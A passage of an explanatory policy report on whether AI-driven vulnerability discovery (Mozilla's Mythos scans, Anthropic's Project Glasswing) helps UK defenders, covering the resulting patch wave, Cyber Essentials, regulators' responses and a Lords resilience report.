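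## Will AI that finds software flaws help defenders in the end?

Faster attacks matter less if there are fewer flaws to attack. Horne's most hopeful claim depends on this. He repeated the claim a week after the letter, telling the CYBERUK conference that tools like Mythos could be a "net positive", according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security*. By late 2026 software makers had shown that they could use AI to remove hundreds of old flaws, but there was much less evidence that this had made their customers safer.

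### Why makers might win

A software maker can search a program for flaws before release, when customers don't have to install the fixes and most attackers have no copy. The maker has the source code, knows how the program is supposed to work and can change it. Once a flaw is gone, no later attacker can use it, however good their tools, so the number of old flaws should fall if the maker keeps searching. The organisations that run the software can also take a server off the internet or limit which files a program can reach.

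Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published the best-known result. In April 2026 it released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos had found. An earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argued in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that attackers had held the advantage because an expert could spend months reading code and find one flaw that the makers' automated tools had missed. If a machine can find everything an expert can, the attacker gains much less from those months of work. Holley also wrote that "the defects are finite." He had seen no flaw from Mythos that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and he did not expect future models to discover wholly new kinds.

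The jump from 22 to 271 is a poor measure of how much better Mythos is than Opus 4.6, because Mozilla changed its method as well as its model. After Anthropic sent the first batch of flaws in February, Mozilla built its own system for directing the models. The system has a model search one file and write a test to trigger any flaw it suspects, then discards the suspected flaws that can't be reproduced. Mozilla ran many of these searches in parallel. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that even Opus 4.6 found an impressive number of unknown vulnerabilities this way, so the older model might have found some of the 271.

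Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 Firefox flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It bases a high rating on symptoms such as a crash caused by using memory the program has already released, and it generally doesn't build an exploit to check that an attacker could use the flaw. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a closed-off process with few powers, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over the browser. The 271 flaws were therefore not 271 separate ways to break in. Fixing one flaw can block an attack that depends on several, but nobody knows how many attacks the 271 fixes prevented.

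The result does show that serious flaws can survive years of expert attention. Two of the flaws Mozilla described were 15 and 20 years old. It also shows that a well-staffed software maker can keep up with the discoveries for a while. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code. Some of the most encouraging evidence came from the model's failures. Mozilla had earlier redesigned part of the browser to block a family of sandbox escapes, and it found in its logs that the model had tried that route many times without success.

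It is harder to tell whether Firefox is running out of flaws. Firefox 160, released in November, fixed almost 100 CVEs, about half of them high severity, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). That number can't be compared with the 271, because Mozilla often groups many bugs under one CVE. Three entries in Firefox 150, for example, covered 316 bugs. A better test would be how many flaws the same amount of searching finds in each release. In May, Mozilla said it had not yet found all the old bugs.

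### The government's own code

Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, gave a similar account of AI in government at the Infosecurity Europe conference in June. He said officials were using frontier models to find vulnerabilities "before the adversary does", including some that would once have taken weeks or months to find. He also said the models were "democratizing" penetration testing and red teaming, in which specialists attack an organisation's systems with its permission to expose weaknesses. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"* (Witts, 2026) reported the remarks, which included no figures.

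In a month-long pilot, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which the NCSC runs jointly with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had teams from nine government organisations scan their published code with frontier models. They found 407 weaknesses and spent £13,000 on the models, or about £32 per weakness before staff time. One weakness could have let an outsider run commands on an automated government system by posting a specially written comment on a proposed code change. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* says that teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

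This is good evidence for Horne's claim on a small scale, because the organisations that found the flaws also had the power to fix them. However, some of the 407 flaws were already known and guarded against. Because the code was public, a hostile intelligence service could have run a similar search at a similar cost. The government was safer only because its own teams found the flaws before anyone else used them.

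### What Mythos added

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos, treating finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for it as separate skills. It combined about 15 sets of tests, mostly of exploit building, and compared Mythos with the trend in models since early 2025. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that the model is about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

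The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Reports of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of credits for using Mythos, so the rise may be due to more searching as well as a better model. Epoch AI did find that Mythos raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

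The maintainers of curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners on their code before they tried Mythos. Mythos found one low-severity vulnerability, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding issues than the earlier tools. The result is encouraging for Horne because it is what one would expect if the maintainers had already used the earlier scans to fix most of the flaws that such models can find. But current models may also share the same blind spots, in which case a later model could find more flaws.

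Epoch AI's distinction matters to the long-run claim because a maker can repair a flaw without a working exploit, while an attacker can do little without one. Mythos therefore improved most clearly at the skill attackers need most. Makers benefit too, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves their staff from chasing false alarms. If older and cheaper models were already good at finding flaws, neither defenders nor attackers had to wait for access to Mythos to start looking for them.

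According to a commentary from RUSI, the British defence think tank, if attackers and defenders can find the same vulnerabilities, the advantage will move to areas where people can still do something AI can't, such as recruiting an insider. On that view, better software would help defenders, but some attackers would find another way in.

### From a finding to a fix

The results from Project Glasswing show that flaws were being found much faster than they were being fixed. By 22 May, Anthropic's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic had also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. The scans found 23,019 possible flaws, of which Mythos rated 6,202 high severity or critical.

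Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real, and 1,094 to be as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which they had patched 75. Each patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) notes that the usual 90 days for a repair had barely begun, and that its count missed some patches. But it also says the project was adding work to an overloaded system, and describes the period of rapid discovery and slow patching as a source of new risks.

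Schneier on Security was less patient in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), calling the data "fishy" and criticising Anthropic for withholding details. By September the May reports had passed the 90-day mark, and Anthropic updated its public ledger of disclosed flaws. Garrity (2026) reviewed the ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* for VulnCheck, which sells advice on which flaws to fix first. By then Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings. The ledger listed 202 as fixed and Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, both less than 2% of the total.

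Only about 2,500 of the findings had reached a maintainer, though, so most were not yet waiting for a repair. The slowest step was the human checking done before a flaw is reported. That checking was clearly necessary, because among flaws that both the model and a maintainer had rated, the model rated 91.5% as high severity or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%.

Companies with their own programmers fixed flaws much faster. Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, which Anthropic said was largely because they were fixing their own code. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company says it will steadily move its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patched software into use.

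The NCSC had anticipated the same difficulty. On 11 May it published *10 questions to ask when using AI models to find vulnerabilities* (2026), signed by Ruth C, the head of its vulnerability management group. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* summarises the advice. Organisations should first ask what they want to achieve, because finding flaws does not in itself make them safer, and can make things worse if they have no process for ranking and fixing what they find. For most, installing patches for known flaws and controlling access matter more than hunting for zero-days.

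Using AI to find flaws also carries risks. An organisation may send confidential code to an AI company's servers in another country, or give a model enough access to damage a working system. The NCSC advised organisations that went ahead to start with whatever outsiders can reach, and to have both AI and people check the results.

This is more guarded than Chichester's remarks three weeks later, but the two are consistent if we consider who wrote the software. A government department that finds a flaw in its own code can fix it that afternoon, while a furniture maker that finds one in its accounting package can only report it, switch the package off or wait. The NCSC still said that keeping pace with frontier AI would almost certainly be critical to resilience over the next decade.

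### The patch wave

Ollie Whitehouse based his October 2025 forecast of a "painful correction" on the same shortage of people to deal with the results. He said there was a certain "beauty" in not knowing how vulnerable the country was, but that AI would soon end that ignorance and leave organisations with "some really hard decisions". The Independent also quoted him as calling NCSC staff "AI optimists", so he and Horne agree that AI will help defenders in the end, though Whitehouse puts more emphasis on the difficulties before then.

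His "patch wave" post of May 2026 explains how the correction would reach ordinary organisations. Software makers have to repair old flaws they could once have left alone, because attackers may now find them too. The makers all start searching at about the same time, so many repairs arrive at once.

Whitehouse also advised organisations that can't install every update at once on which to install first. They should start with systems that face the public internet, then move to cloud services and the machines on their own premises, and then prioritise critical security systems among the rest. Computer Weekly adds that flaws already under attack should be fixed first. Organisations should turn on automatic updates where suppliers offer them. According to *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* (Paganini, 2026), the general rule was to "update by default", with exceptions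 for safety-critical systems.

The wave came within months. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) gives figures for three large software makers.

| Security fixes released | All of 2025 | 2026, to October |
|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome on computers | 270 | 3,686 |
| Microsoft (fixes that users must install) | 1,209 | 4,265 |
| Oracle | 1,379 | 3,561 |

Microsoft released another 1,093 fixes in November and credited AI with helping to find so many flaws. Attackers were already exploiting one of the flaws, but Microsoft fixed the others before any known attack, as Horne had hoped.

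These numbers overstate the extra work for customers, because one update can contain hundreds of fixes. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that the number of published vulnerabilities was 114% higher than in all of 2025, while the number of patches in one large catalogue had risen only 22%. But bigger updates are harder to test because they change more at once. The forecast warns against patching "recklessly" and advises trying updates on less important systems first, which takes time.

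In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, saw signs that the rush to patch was breaking things. CNA's *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech outages* (2026) reported that security experts and American officials thought so too, though the causes were still unclear when they spoke. This explanation fits at least one outage badly, because Microsoft traced its own to a bug in a July software update that appeared only under heavy load, so it did not begin with November's patches.

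### Old machines and new code

A published patch can leave some people worse off. If a program's maker repairs a flaw in the current version but not in an older one, attackers can study the repair, learn about a flaw they hadn't known of, and exploit it in the older version. In his post, Whitehouse told organisations to replace unsupported technology or pay to bring it back into support. Chichester admitted that this wouldn't always happen. "We all have systems we can't patch," he said, and he wanted organisations to design their networks with that in mind.

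NDTV reports that Windows 10 accounted for about 41% of web traffic from Windows desktops in India in September 2026. Microsoft sends security fixes for that version only to people who enrol in an extended update programme, which costs nearly 6,000 rupees for the first year and doubles in price each year.

Software makers also keep writing code, which can add new flaws to a finite stock. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws, its programmers add 100 a year, and a search at the end of each year removes half of those present. The total falls to 550 after one year and 325 after two, and eventually settles at 100. If the programmers use AI to write much more code and add 400 flaws a year, it settles at 400. In the long run, the number of flaws depends on how many the programmers add as well as how well they search. Searching new code before release is therefore the most valuable use of these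 tools, and Mozilla planned to scan every change as its programmers made it.

Horne had warned about AI-written code before he wrote the letter. Holley also warned, in a footnote to his optimistic post, that if AI helps to write programs people can no longer understand, bugs may become more complex faster than the tools for finding them improve. Holley's claim that the defects are finite depends on programs staying simple enough for people to reason about.

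Even a very thorough search can leave an attacker with something to use. If a program's maker has fixed 90% of its flaws, and an attacker has independently found 20 of the original flaws at random, the chance that at least one of the 20 still works is 88%. If the maker has fixed 99%, the chance drops to 18%. Most of the benefit comes near the end of the repairs, so attacks may not fall much even while the number of repairs soars. The real odds are probably better for makers, because different searchers often find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

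### When the claim holds, and who pays until then

Horne's claim is most likely to hold for software like Firefox, whose well-staffed maker can search its own code and send updates automatically to most users. It is weaker for a free component that a few volunteers maintain and dozens of companies have built into their products, because each company has to issue its own update. The claim fails for a machine whose maker has stopped supporting it, unless the owner replaces the machine.

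Software makers also need time with good models before attackers have them. Anthropic's restricted release gave some of them a head start, but probably a short one, since AISI estimated that downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Mozilla could make good use of a few months, but a hospital supplier with three programmers and 20 years of neglected code would get less done in that time.

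In the meantime, much of the burden falls on people who did not write the faulty software. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs Mythos had found. Few of its customers could do the same. Many businesses don't know what they need to fix. Morey Haber, an adviser at the security company BeyondTrust, said that most large organisations scan for vulnerabilities once a week at best, and some only once a quarter, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. Consumers with old devices have even fewer choices. About one in five Android devices browsing the web in India runs Android 12 or older. Google no longer sends critical system fixes to those versions, so most of these devices' owners will have to buy a new phone to get those fixes.

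## What did Horne urge organisations to do, and is it enough?

Horne told organisations to follow guidance that the NCSC had already published. According to Digital Watch's summary of the web version, he urged them to reduce unnecessary exposure to attack, apply security updates rapidly, and watch for malicious activity and respond to it quickly. He wanted leaders and boards to champion this work, and he recommended Cyber Essentials as a way to give customers confidence in it. These measures can stop or limit many attacks, including those by criminals using AI. They work less well on systems that nobody can patch, and most small businesses have no certificate to show that they follow these measures.

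### How each measure works

An attacker on the internet can reach only the machines that accept connections from the internet. A company may leave open things no outsider needs, such as an old test website or the settings page of a router. AI lets attackers search for these openings, and for flaws in whatever is behind them, with little effort. Closing an opening protects against every flaw behind it, including zero-days, which have no patch yet. But a shop can't take its website offline, and staff who work from home need some way in.

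Updates protect the systems that have to stay open, provided customers install them before attackers have an exploit. The patch wave makes that harder, and customers also have practical reasons to delay. TechRadar's *Cyber Essentials is no longer a tick-box exercise*, an opinion piece by a security manager, mentions the downtime and constant testing that updates involve on systems in daily use.

Monitoring can help organisations catch intruders who get past their other defences. Intruders usually have to find the valuable files, obtain an administrator's powers and reach other machines, and each step can leave traces. If someone notices a server sending out thousands of files at 3am and disconnects it, the thief gets fewer files. Few small companies react that fast. The security company ESET surveyed 500 people at small and medium-sized firms, which took more than four weeks on average to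 identify and recover from a breach, according to Muncaster's *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (2026). The NCSC's Early Warning service can alert such firms to intrusions they have missed. Enrolment in the service rose by 52% in a year, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

Boards matter because technicians can't make some of the necessary decisions. An IT manager can install a patch, but may not have the authority to shut down the ordering system on a busy Friday or spend £40,000 replacing a machine that still works. In November Horne warned leaders that they might have to explain that they "saw the warning signs, understood the risks and still didn't make the right choices", as Professional Security reported. A board's attention helps only if it changes decisions about money and downtime.

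### An attack on a small firm

Suppose an accountancy firm has a remote-access server that lets its 12 staff open office files from home. Attackers commonly get in through servers like this. According to NCSC figures cited in *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses. It Revealed Them* (Hinton, 2026), 88% of incidents at large organisations began with internet-facing applications, phishing, the misuse of valid accounts or external remote services.

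The server's maker publishes a patch for a serious flaw, and the firm doesn't install it. Criminals use AI to compare the patch with the old code, and five days later they have a working exploit. They then scan the internet for servers of that type.

| What the criminals do | What can stop or limit them | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Find the server by scanning | A firewall that admits only approved addresses, or having no such server | Staff connect from changing addresses, so the server has to stay open |
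| Run the exploit on day five | Installing the patch by day four | The flaw is a zero-day, or the firm waits until day 14 |
| Move from the server to other machines | Separate administrator accounts and a divided network | An administrator's password is stored on the server |
| Copy client files and start ransomware | Malware protection, and an alert that someone acts on | The program is new and nobody is on duty |
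| Demand a ransom | A backup that is disconnected from the network | They threaten to publish the clients' files |

Multi-factor authentication, a second check at login such as a code from a phone, would stop many criminals who have stolen only an employee's password. It may not stop attacks that exploit software flaws, because some of them take over a server without logging in.

The firm could avoid most of this by moving its files to a cloud service and switching the server off. The cloud company would install the updates, usually faster than a firm with no IT staff could. The accountants would still have to control who can log in, and they would depend on the cloud company's security as well as their own.

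### What Cyber Essentials requires

The certificate turns part of Horne's advice into rules that a firm can check. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026) sets out five technical controls:

- Firewalls block incoming connections by default, unless the user has logged in. Someone with authority has to approve each exception and record the business reason for it.
- Secure configuration means removing unnecessary accounts and software and changing default passwords.
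- Security update management means using only software that its supplier still supports, and installing important fixes on time.
- User access control limits people to what their work requires. Administrators need a separate account for that role, and logins to cloud services need multi-factor authentication.
- Malware protection means running anti-malware software or allowing only approved programs.

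Firms have 14 days from release to install an update if the supplier describes the flaw it fixes as critical or high risk, if the flaw scores at least 7 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, or if the supplier gives no details of severity. The NCSC thinks that waiting longer is a serious risk and that a shorter deadline may be impractical. Firms must also turn on automatic updates where they can, which makes the deadline much easier to meet.

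The current version of the Cyber Essentials rules took effect on 27 April 2026, twelve days after the ministers' letter. Organisations that patch serious flaws late now fail automatically, according to Industrial News' *Cyber Essentials raises bar on cyber basics*. The timing is a coincidence, since IASME, which operates the scheme, had outlined the changes in February in its *Important Update* (2026), before Mythos was publicly known.

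The fourteen-day deadline looks slow beside Horne's talk of "minutes". In the earlier exposure example, a firm that patches on the final day is open to attack for nine days if the exploit takes five. Adkins reports in *How quickly should you install security updates?*, a guide from a company that sells certification, that the NCSC now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. If so, a firm could pass the assessment for the agency's own certificate and still fall well short of its advice.

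The certificate also omits some of the protections in the accountancy example. Monitoring is not one of the five controls, although Horne recommended it. Backups are not a requirement either, though the NCSC strongly recommends them.

The assessment also excludes custom-built parts of websites. If a developer wrote the faulty search box described earlier specifically for one company, that company could still get its certificate. This gap matters more now that AI makes obscure code easy to study. To address it, the NCSC recommends better development and testing, and refers companies to a separate code of practice on software security.

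Cyber Essentials has two levels. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body checks its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an outside assessor tests a sample of its systems. Both certificates are valid for a year, so neither guarantees that a firm has installed recent patches.

### Does the certificate reduce attacks?

The government's main evidence is a study it commissioned for the scheme's tenth anniversary. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate, and also drew on 33 longer interviews and three case studies. Among the holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 85% thought the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks.

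These are opinions, and people who have paid for a certificate may overrate it. Pye Tait Consulting found that holders thought it highly likely they would have put the controls in place anyway. It suggested that these holders might have been more careful from the start, or overconfident. Holders rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never been certified, which counts against the idea that certificates make firms complacent.

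The study also cites 2015 research in which the five controls dealt with 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined. This supports Horne's view that familiar measures work against familiar weaknesses. But the 99% figure covers flaws that the controls can deal with. It is little evidence of whether a firm would apply the fix before an attacker arrived, and AI mainly affects that timing.

Ministers more often quote insurance data. The NCSC says organisations with the certificate are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim, a figure it got from the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification.

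This data does not prove that the scheme works, although Feryal Clark, then the cyber security minister, said in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that it could "prove" this. Certified and uncertified firms may differ in other ways. Suppose 1% of careful firms and 5% of careless firms make a claim each year, and all the careful firms but none of the careless ones get certified. Certified firms would then be 80% less likely to claim even if the certificate did nothing. The free insurance is also only for organisations with a turnover below £20 million, so its provider's data may not apply well to large companies.

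The figure is also old. Clark used it in 2024, and the government was still using it in September 2026. It can't show how well the certificate works against attackers who have the latest models. The case for the certificate therefore rests partly on how attacks happen. In ESET's survey, most incidents came from phishing, unpatched flaws, weak passwords or a lack of monitoring, and the five controls address all of these except the lack of monitoring.

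### How many organisations have one

Organisations received 61,430 certificates in the year to 30 June 2026, according to DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026), a government bulletin. Of these, 46,245 were at the basic level and 15,185 at the Plus level. The total was 20% higher than a year earlier. The total counts some organisations twice, because every Plus certificate requires a basic one first.

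The better number is therefore 46,245. Nearly three-quarters of those were renewals, which leaves roughly 12,000 organisations with a new certificate. Muncaster's comparison of the total with the UK's 5.7 million small and medium-sized businesses makes the scheme look especially small, because many of those businesses are people who work alone. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), from a company that sells certification, uses the official figures to compare certificates with the number of businesses that have employees. On that basis, roughly half of large employers and about a quarter of medium-sized firms have a certificate, but only 7.4% of small firms and 1.4% of micro firms, the smallest category, do.

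Small firms are furthest behind on this part of Horne's advice, and their owners are less likely to read the Financial Times. The letter's readers were therefore the people most likely to have followed the advice already.

### Old advice that many firms ignore

The most common criticism of the April letters was that they repeated old advice. Muhammad Yahya Patel, an adviser at Huntress, told IT Security Guru that the ministers' recommendations weren't new, and that ministers were repeating them because too many businesses still hadn't acted. Official survey data supports his point about inaction. IBTimes UK's *Cyber Essentials in 2026* (2026) reports that 74% of 2,112 businesses had a password policy but only 47% used two-factor authentication.

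Horne's reply would be that AI makes the old advice more expensive to ignore. The UK government puts the average cost of a significant cyber incident at £195,000. If a firm has a 1% chance of such an incident each year, its expected loss is £1,950, and an owner might reasonably refuse to spend £5,000 a year on prevention. If AI raises the chance to 5%, the expected loss is £9,750, and the same spending is worthwhile if it prevents most of the risk.

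But the owner has to know that the odds have changed. A firm that has never had a serious attack gets no signal that the chance of one has risen from 1% to 5%, and Pye Tait Consulting's survey suggests that uncertified organisations worry less to begin with.

The certificate figures are an early test of whether the letters changed behaviour. The annual total rose by 2,340 in the three months after March 2026, from 59,090 to 61,430. It had been 51,068 at the end of June 2025, according to the UK government, so the average rise over the year was about 2,590 a quarter. The rise in the quarter when the letters came out was slightly below that average, so there was no rush for certificates by the end of June. However, firms need time to prepare for an assessment, and some may have improved their security without seeking a certificate.

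The government has since set up a £2.4 million fund, announced on 3 November, that gives small and medium-sized firms a 75% discount on a new certificate until March 2027, or until the money runs out. techUK's *Government launches package to support SMEs with cyber resilience* (2026) describes the scheme. The discount may do more than another warning to persuade owners who know about the risk but have put off paying. But the certificate often costs less than the improvements needed to get it, and a firm with an obsolete server still has to pay for a new one.

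### Systems that nobody can patch

Installing updates quickly doesn't help a machine whose supplier no longer issues them, and the public sector has many such machines. In May 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, reported an official estimate that legacy technology made up 28% of the public sector's IT. By January 2025 officials had identified 319 legacy systems in government and rated about a quarter of them as high risk, but didn't know how many there were in total, according to the committee's *Cyber threats*.

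The usual answer is to replace these systems, or isolate them until they can be replaced. The Cyber Essentials rules require a firm to remove unsupported software or move it to a separate part of the network with no traffic to or from the internet. To reach an isolated system, an attacker has to break into another machine first and find a route from there. Isolation would return some industrial equipment to its original setup, since ITPro notes that many old systems in sectors such as energy were never meant to be online.

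Isolation suits a machine that can do its job without a network connection, but it is poorly suited to a hospital booking system or a factory controller that engineers need to adjust from another city. Isolated machines also fall outside the certificate's scope, so a firm can display the certificate even though the assessor has not checked some of its most fragile equipment.

By November the NCSC was emphasising a more ambitious remedy. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), the NCSC thinks people who patch flaws one at a time can't keep up with machines that find them, so technology should prevent whole classes of flaw and limit the damage from the rest. In the search-box example, programmers can use database tools that always keep a visitor's text separate from the command. SQL injection then fails even if a programmer is careless elsewhere.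 This approach would reduce the need for the fast patching Horne urged, but software makers decide whether to adopt it, not the organisations he was addressing.

### The case for and against compulsion

A company can ignore voluntary advice, and its customers and suppliers may suffer when it does. Horne's recommendations, as reported, also place no duty on software makers.

Dan Jarvis defended the government's approach at CYBERUK. He said its role was to set the standard, share intelligence and provide support and guidance, but that no government could "substitute for the decisions" each organisation has to make, according to the UK government. He also announced £90 million for cyber resilience. Jarvis is right that legislation has limits, because a law can require a company to have a patching process, but its managers still have to decide whether to interrupt sales to install a patch. Those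 limits don't justify leaving out legal duties altogether.

Ministers launched the Cyber Resilience Pledge in July, and more than 140 firms had signed it by mid-September. Signatories promise to make cyber security a board responsibility, join Early Warning and require Cyber Essentials across their supply chains. The pledge doesn't include a deadline for fixing flaws in signatories' own products.

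The companies that sign are probably among the more careful ones already. The pledge could reach others through its supply-chain promise, because a small supplier is more likely to listen to its largest customer than to a minister. If each of 140 signatories brought in 100 uncertified suppliers, that would add 14,000 certificates, more than the whole scheme added in the past year. The government has set aside £7 million until March 2029 to help such suppliers, or £500 for each of the 14,000. The supply-chain promise would put no pressure on a careless firm that sells directly to the public.

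Some industries are set to face legal requirements. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill builds on 2018 regulations covering essential and digital services, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. It would bring new sectors under those rules and give ministers new powers. The bill had completed its committee stage in the House of Lords by mid-September 2026 and was still before the Lords in October. The Lords must complete the remaining stages and agree any changes with the House of Commons before the bill can become law.

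The bill will not settle the argument about ordinary companies, because most furniture makers and restaurants would remain outside it, along with many of the companies that write their software. Muncaster reports that the bill does create a legal duty to manage cyber risk in supply chains, so regulated firms may demand more from their suppliers, including software makers.

The bill's slow progress supports Horne's decision to appeal directly to companies. AI models' hacking abilities were improving faster than Parliament usually passes laws, whereas a letter could reach boards the same day. But an appeal to self-interest may not be enough for software makers, because when they save money on testing, their customers bear much of the resulting losses.

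### What regulators did

Existing regulators can give Horne's advice more force without waiting for a new law. In April, Natalie Black, who runs Ofcom's infrastructure work, wrote to communications companies telling them to follow NCSC advice and use measures in line with the Cyber Assessment Framework, which is more demanding than Cyber Essentials (Black, 2026, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*). She also promised to contact them again to "take stock of progress", which gives them a reason to act that a letter in a newspaper doesn't.

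Financial firms received a similar message from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury. In a joint statement, the three warn that frontier models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve in cyber attacks, at greater speed and lower cost. They tell firms to rank and fix more vulnerabilities, faster, using automation where appropriate, and to plan for flaws in suppliers' products and open-source software. Firms should also take account of unsupported systems when deciding what to spend.

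That is more specific than Horne's list, particularly on suppliers. But the three bodies said they did not intend to introduce new expectations. They were reminding banks of existing duties, and the value of the reminder depends on how hard supervisors press banks to meet them.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, covers far more companies, because almost any employer holds personal data and the law requires appropriate security for it. In *Five steps to protect your organisation from AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), published on 14 May, the ICO says it expects organisations holding personal data to have the five Cyber Essentials controls. Even a furniture maker therefore has a legal reason to take these controls seriously, although the ICO doesn't routinely inspect small firms and its powers concern personal data, not problems such as a stopped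 production line.

The ICO also disagrees, at least in emphasis, with the ministers' message that the steps for AI threats are the traditional ones. It warns that against AI-powered attacks "foundational security alone is not enough", and it wants several layers of defence so that one failure doesn't expose everything. It also advises organisations to test an incident plan, keep offline copies of important documents and delete personal data they no longer need. The accountancy firm could do that last step cheaply. If it had deleted the files of clients who left ten years ago, the criminals could not have threatened to publish them.

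### Parliament's criticism in November

On 16 November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee published "Are we ready? Building a culture of resilience", the results of a nine-month inquiry. The committee had questioned an official from the Government Cyber Unit and an executive from Accenture's security business on 16 April, the day after the ministers' letter, according to its *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026).

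The committee concluded that the government "appears complacent" and that the UK is underprepared. Its main complaint was that official plans deal with one emergency at a time rather than several at once, such as an AI-driven cyber attack during an interruption to the water supply, as London Loves Business' *'Britain is dangerously exposed'* reported. The peers also said many plans were out of date and warned that AI could make cyber threats larger and more complex.

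Horne was mostly trying to prevent break-ins, while the committee wanted to know how a successful one would affect everyone else. Nine retailers sell about 94.5% of the food in British supermarkets, according to *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report* (Raj, 2026). A successful attack on one of them could do more harm than attacks on hundreds of small firms, so the number of certificates is a poor measure of how well the country would cope.

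The committee recommended a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, a national strategy within six months and an annual statement to Parliament by the prime minister. Its most relevant proposal for Horne's readers was a legal duty on public and private organisations in sectors such as food, energy, water and medicines to carry out regular stress tests. A supermarket chain could learn from a test that it can't restock its shops without its ordering system, and have time to prepare a manual method. Rehearsing would also make it easier for organisations to respond quickly, as Horne urged. However, the duty would cost companies money and wouldn't make their software safer.

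A survey published around the same time found similar worries among MPs. *Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reports that 51% thought the country was failing to keep pace with cyber risks and 47% considered it unprepared for a major attack on critical infrastructure. NCC Group, which ran the survey, sells security services. The results came soon after attacks on supermarket refrigeration in Europe, so the MPs' answers may reflect the news as much as any study of British defences.

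The Cabinet Office thanked the committee and promised to review the report carefully. It pointed to Be Ready, a campaign encouraging households to keep emergency supplies, and to plans for what it called the largest home defence exercise in recent history. That exercise, Albiston Shadow, will test the government's response to hybrid attacks in 2027, according to London Loves Business' *Lords warn 'government appears complacent' over national security*. The exercise would partly answer the complaint about untested plans. In the replies reporters quoted, the government neither accepted nor rejected the proposal to make companies run their own tests.

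## Did events after April bear the letter out?

As Horne had predicted, attackers used AI much more in the autumn of 2026 and mostly targeted weaknesses that organisations already knew how to fix. But the NCSC traced the rise to weak passwords and careless settings, more than to the unpatched software that had prompted much of his urgency in April. By the autumn Horne had become more alarmed and had started to put dates on his forecasts.

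### Horne's statements from April to July

Horne gave his CYBERUK keynote about a week after the letter. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) dates it to Tuesday, 21 April, a day earlier than some accounts. That week he sounded both more hopeful and more insistent than in the letter. At the conference he spoke of a "net positive", and on Sky News he spoke of "10 times urgency" and patching times falling to minutes.

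In the Sky News interview, Horne said that AI was not a national security threat at present. He also told Manthorpe that the models could "do the work of a huge number of people in an instant". The two remarks are compatible if the danger lies in the number of attacks.

Horne also said in the keynote that if the UK were in or near a conflict, it would probably face attacks by politically motivated hackers on the scale of today's ransomware, ITPro reported. Victims of those attacks, he said, would not have the option of paying a ransom to help them recover. Computer Weekly's *Nation states responsible for ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks against UK* adds that he wanted organisations to build layers of defence so that they could keep operating after a successful attack. The letter's advice was mostly about preventing break-ins and spotting them quickly.

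Martin Riley of the security company Bridewell was less worried about Russian state attacks on British industrial equipment and critical infrastructure, which he said were "not what we are seeing in volume right now", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’*. But he did expect more attacks from Iran and its allies.

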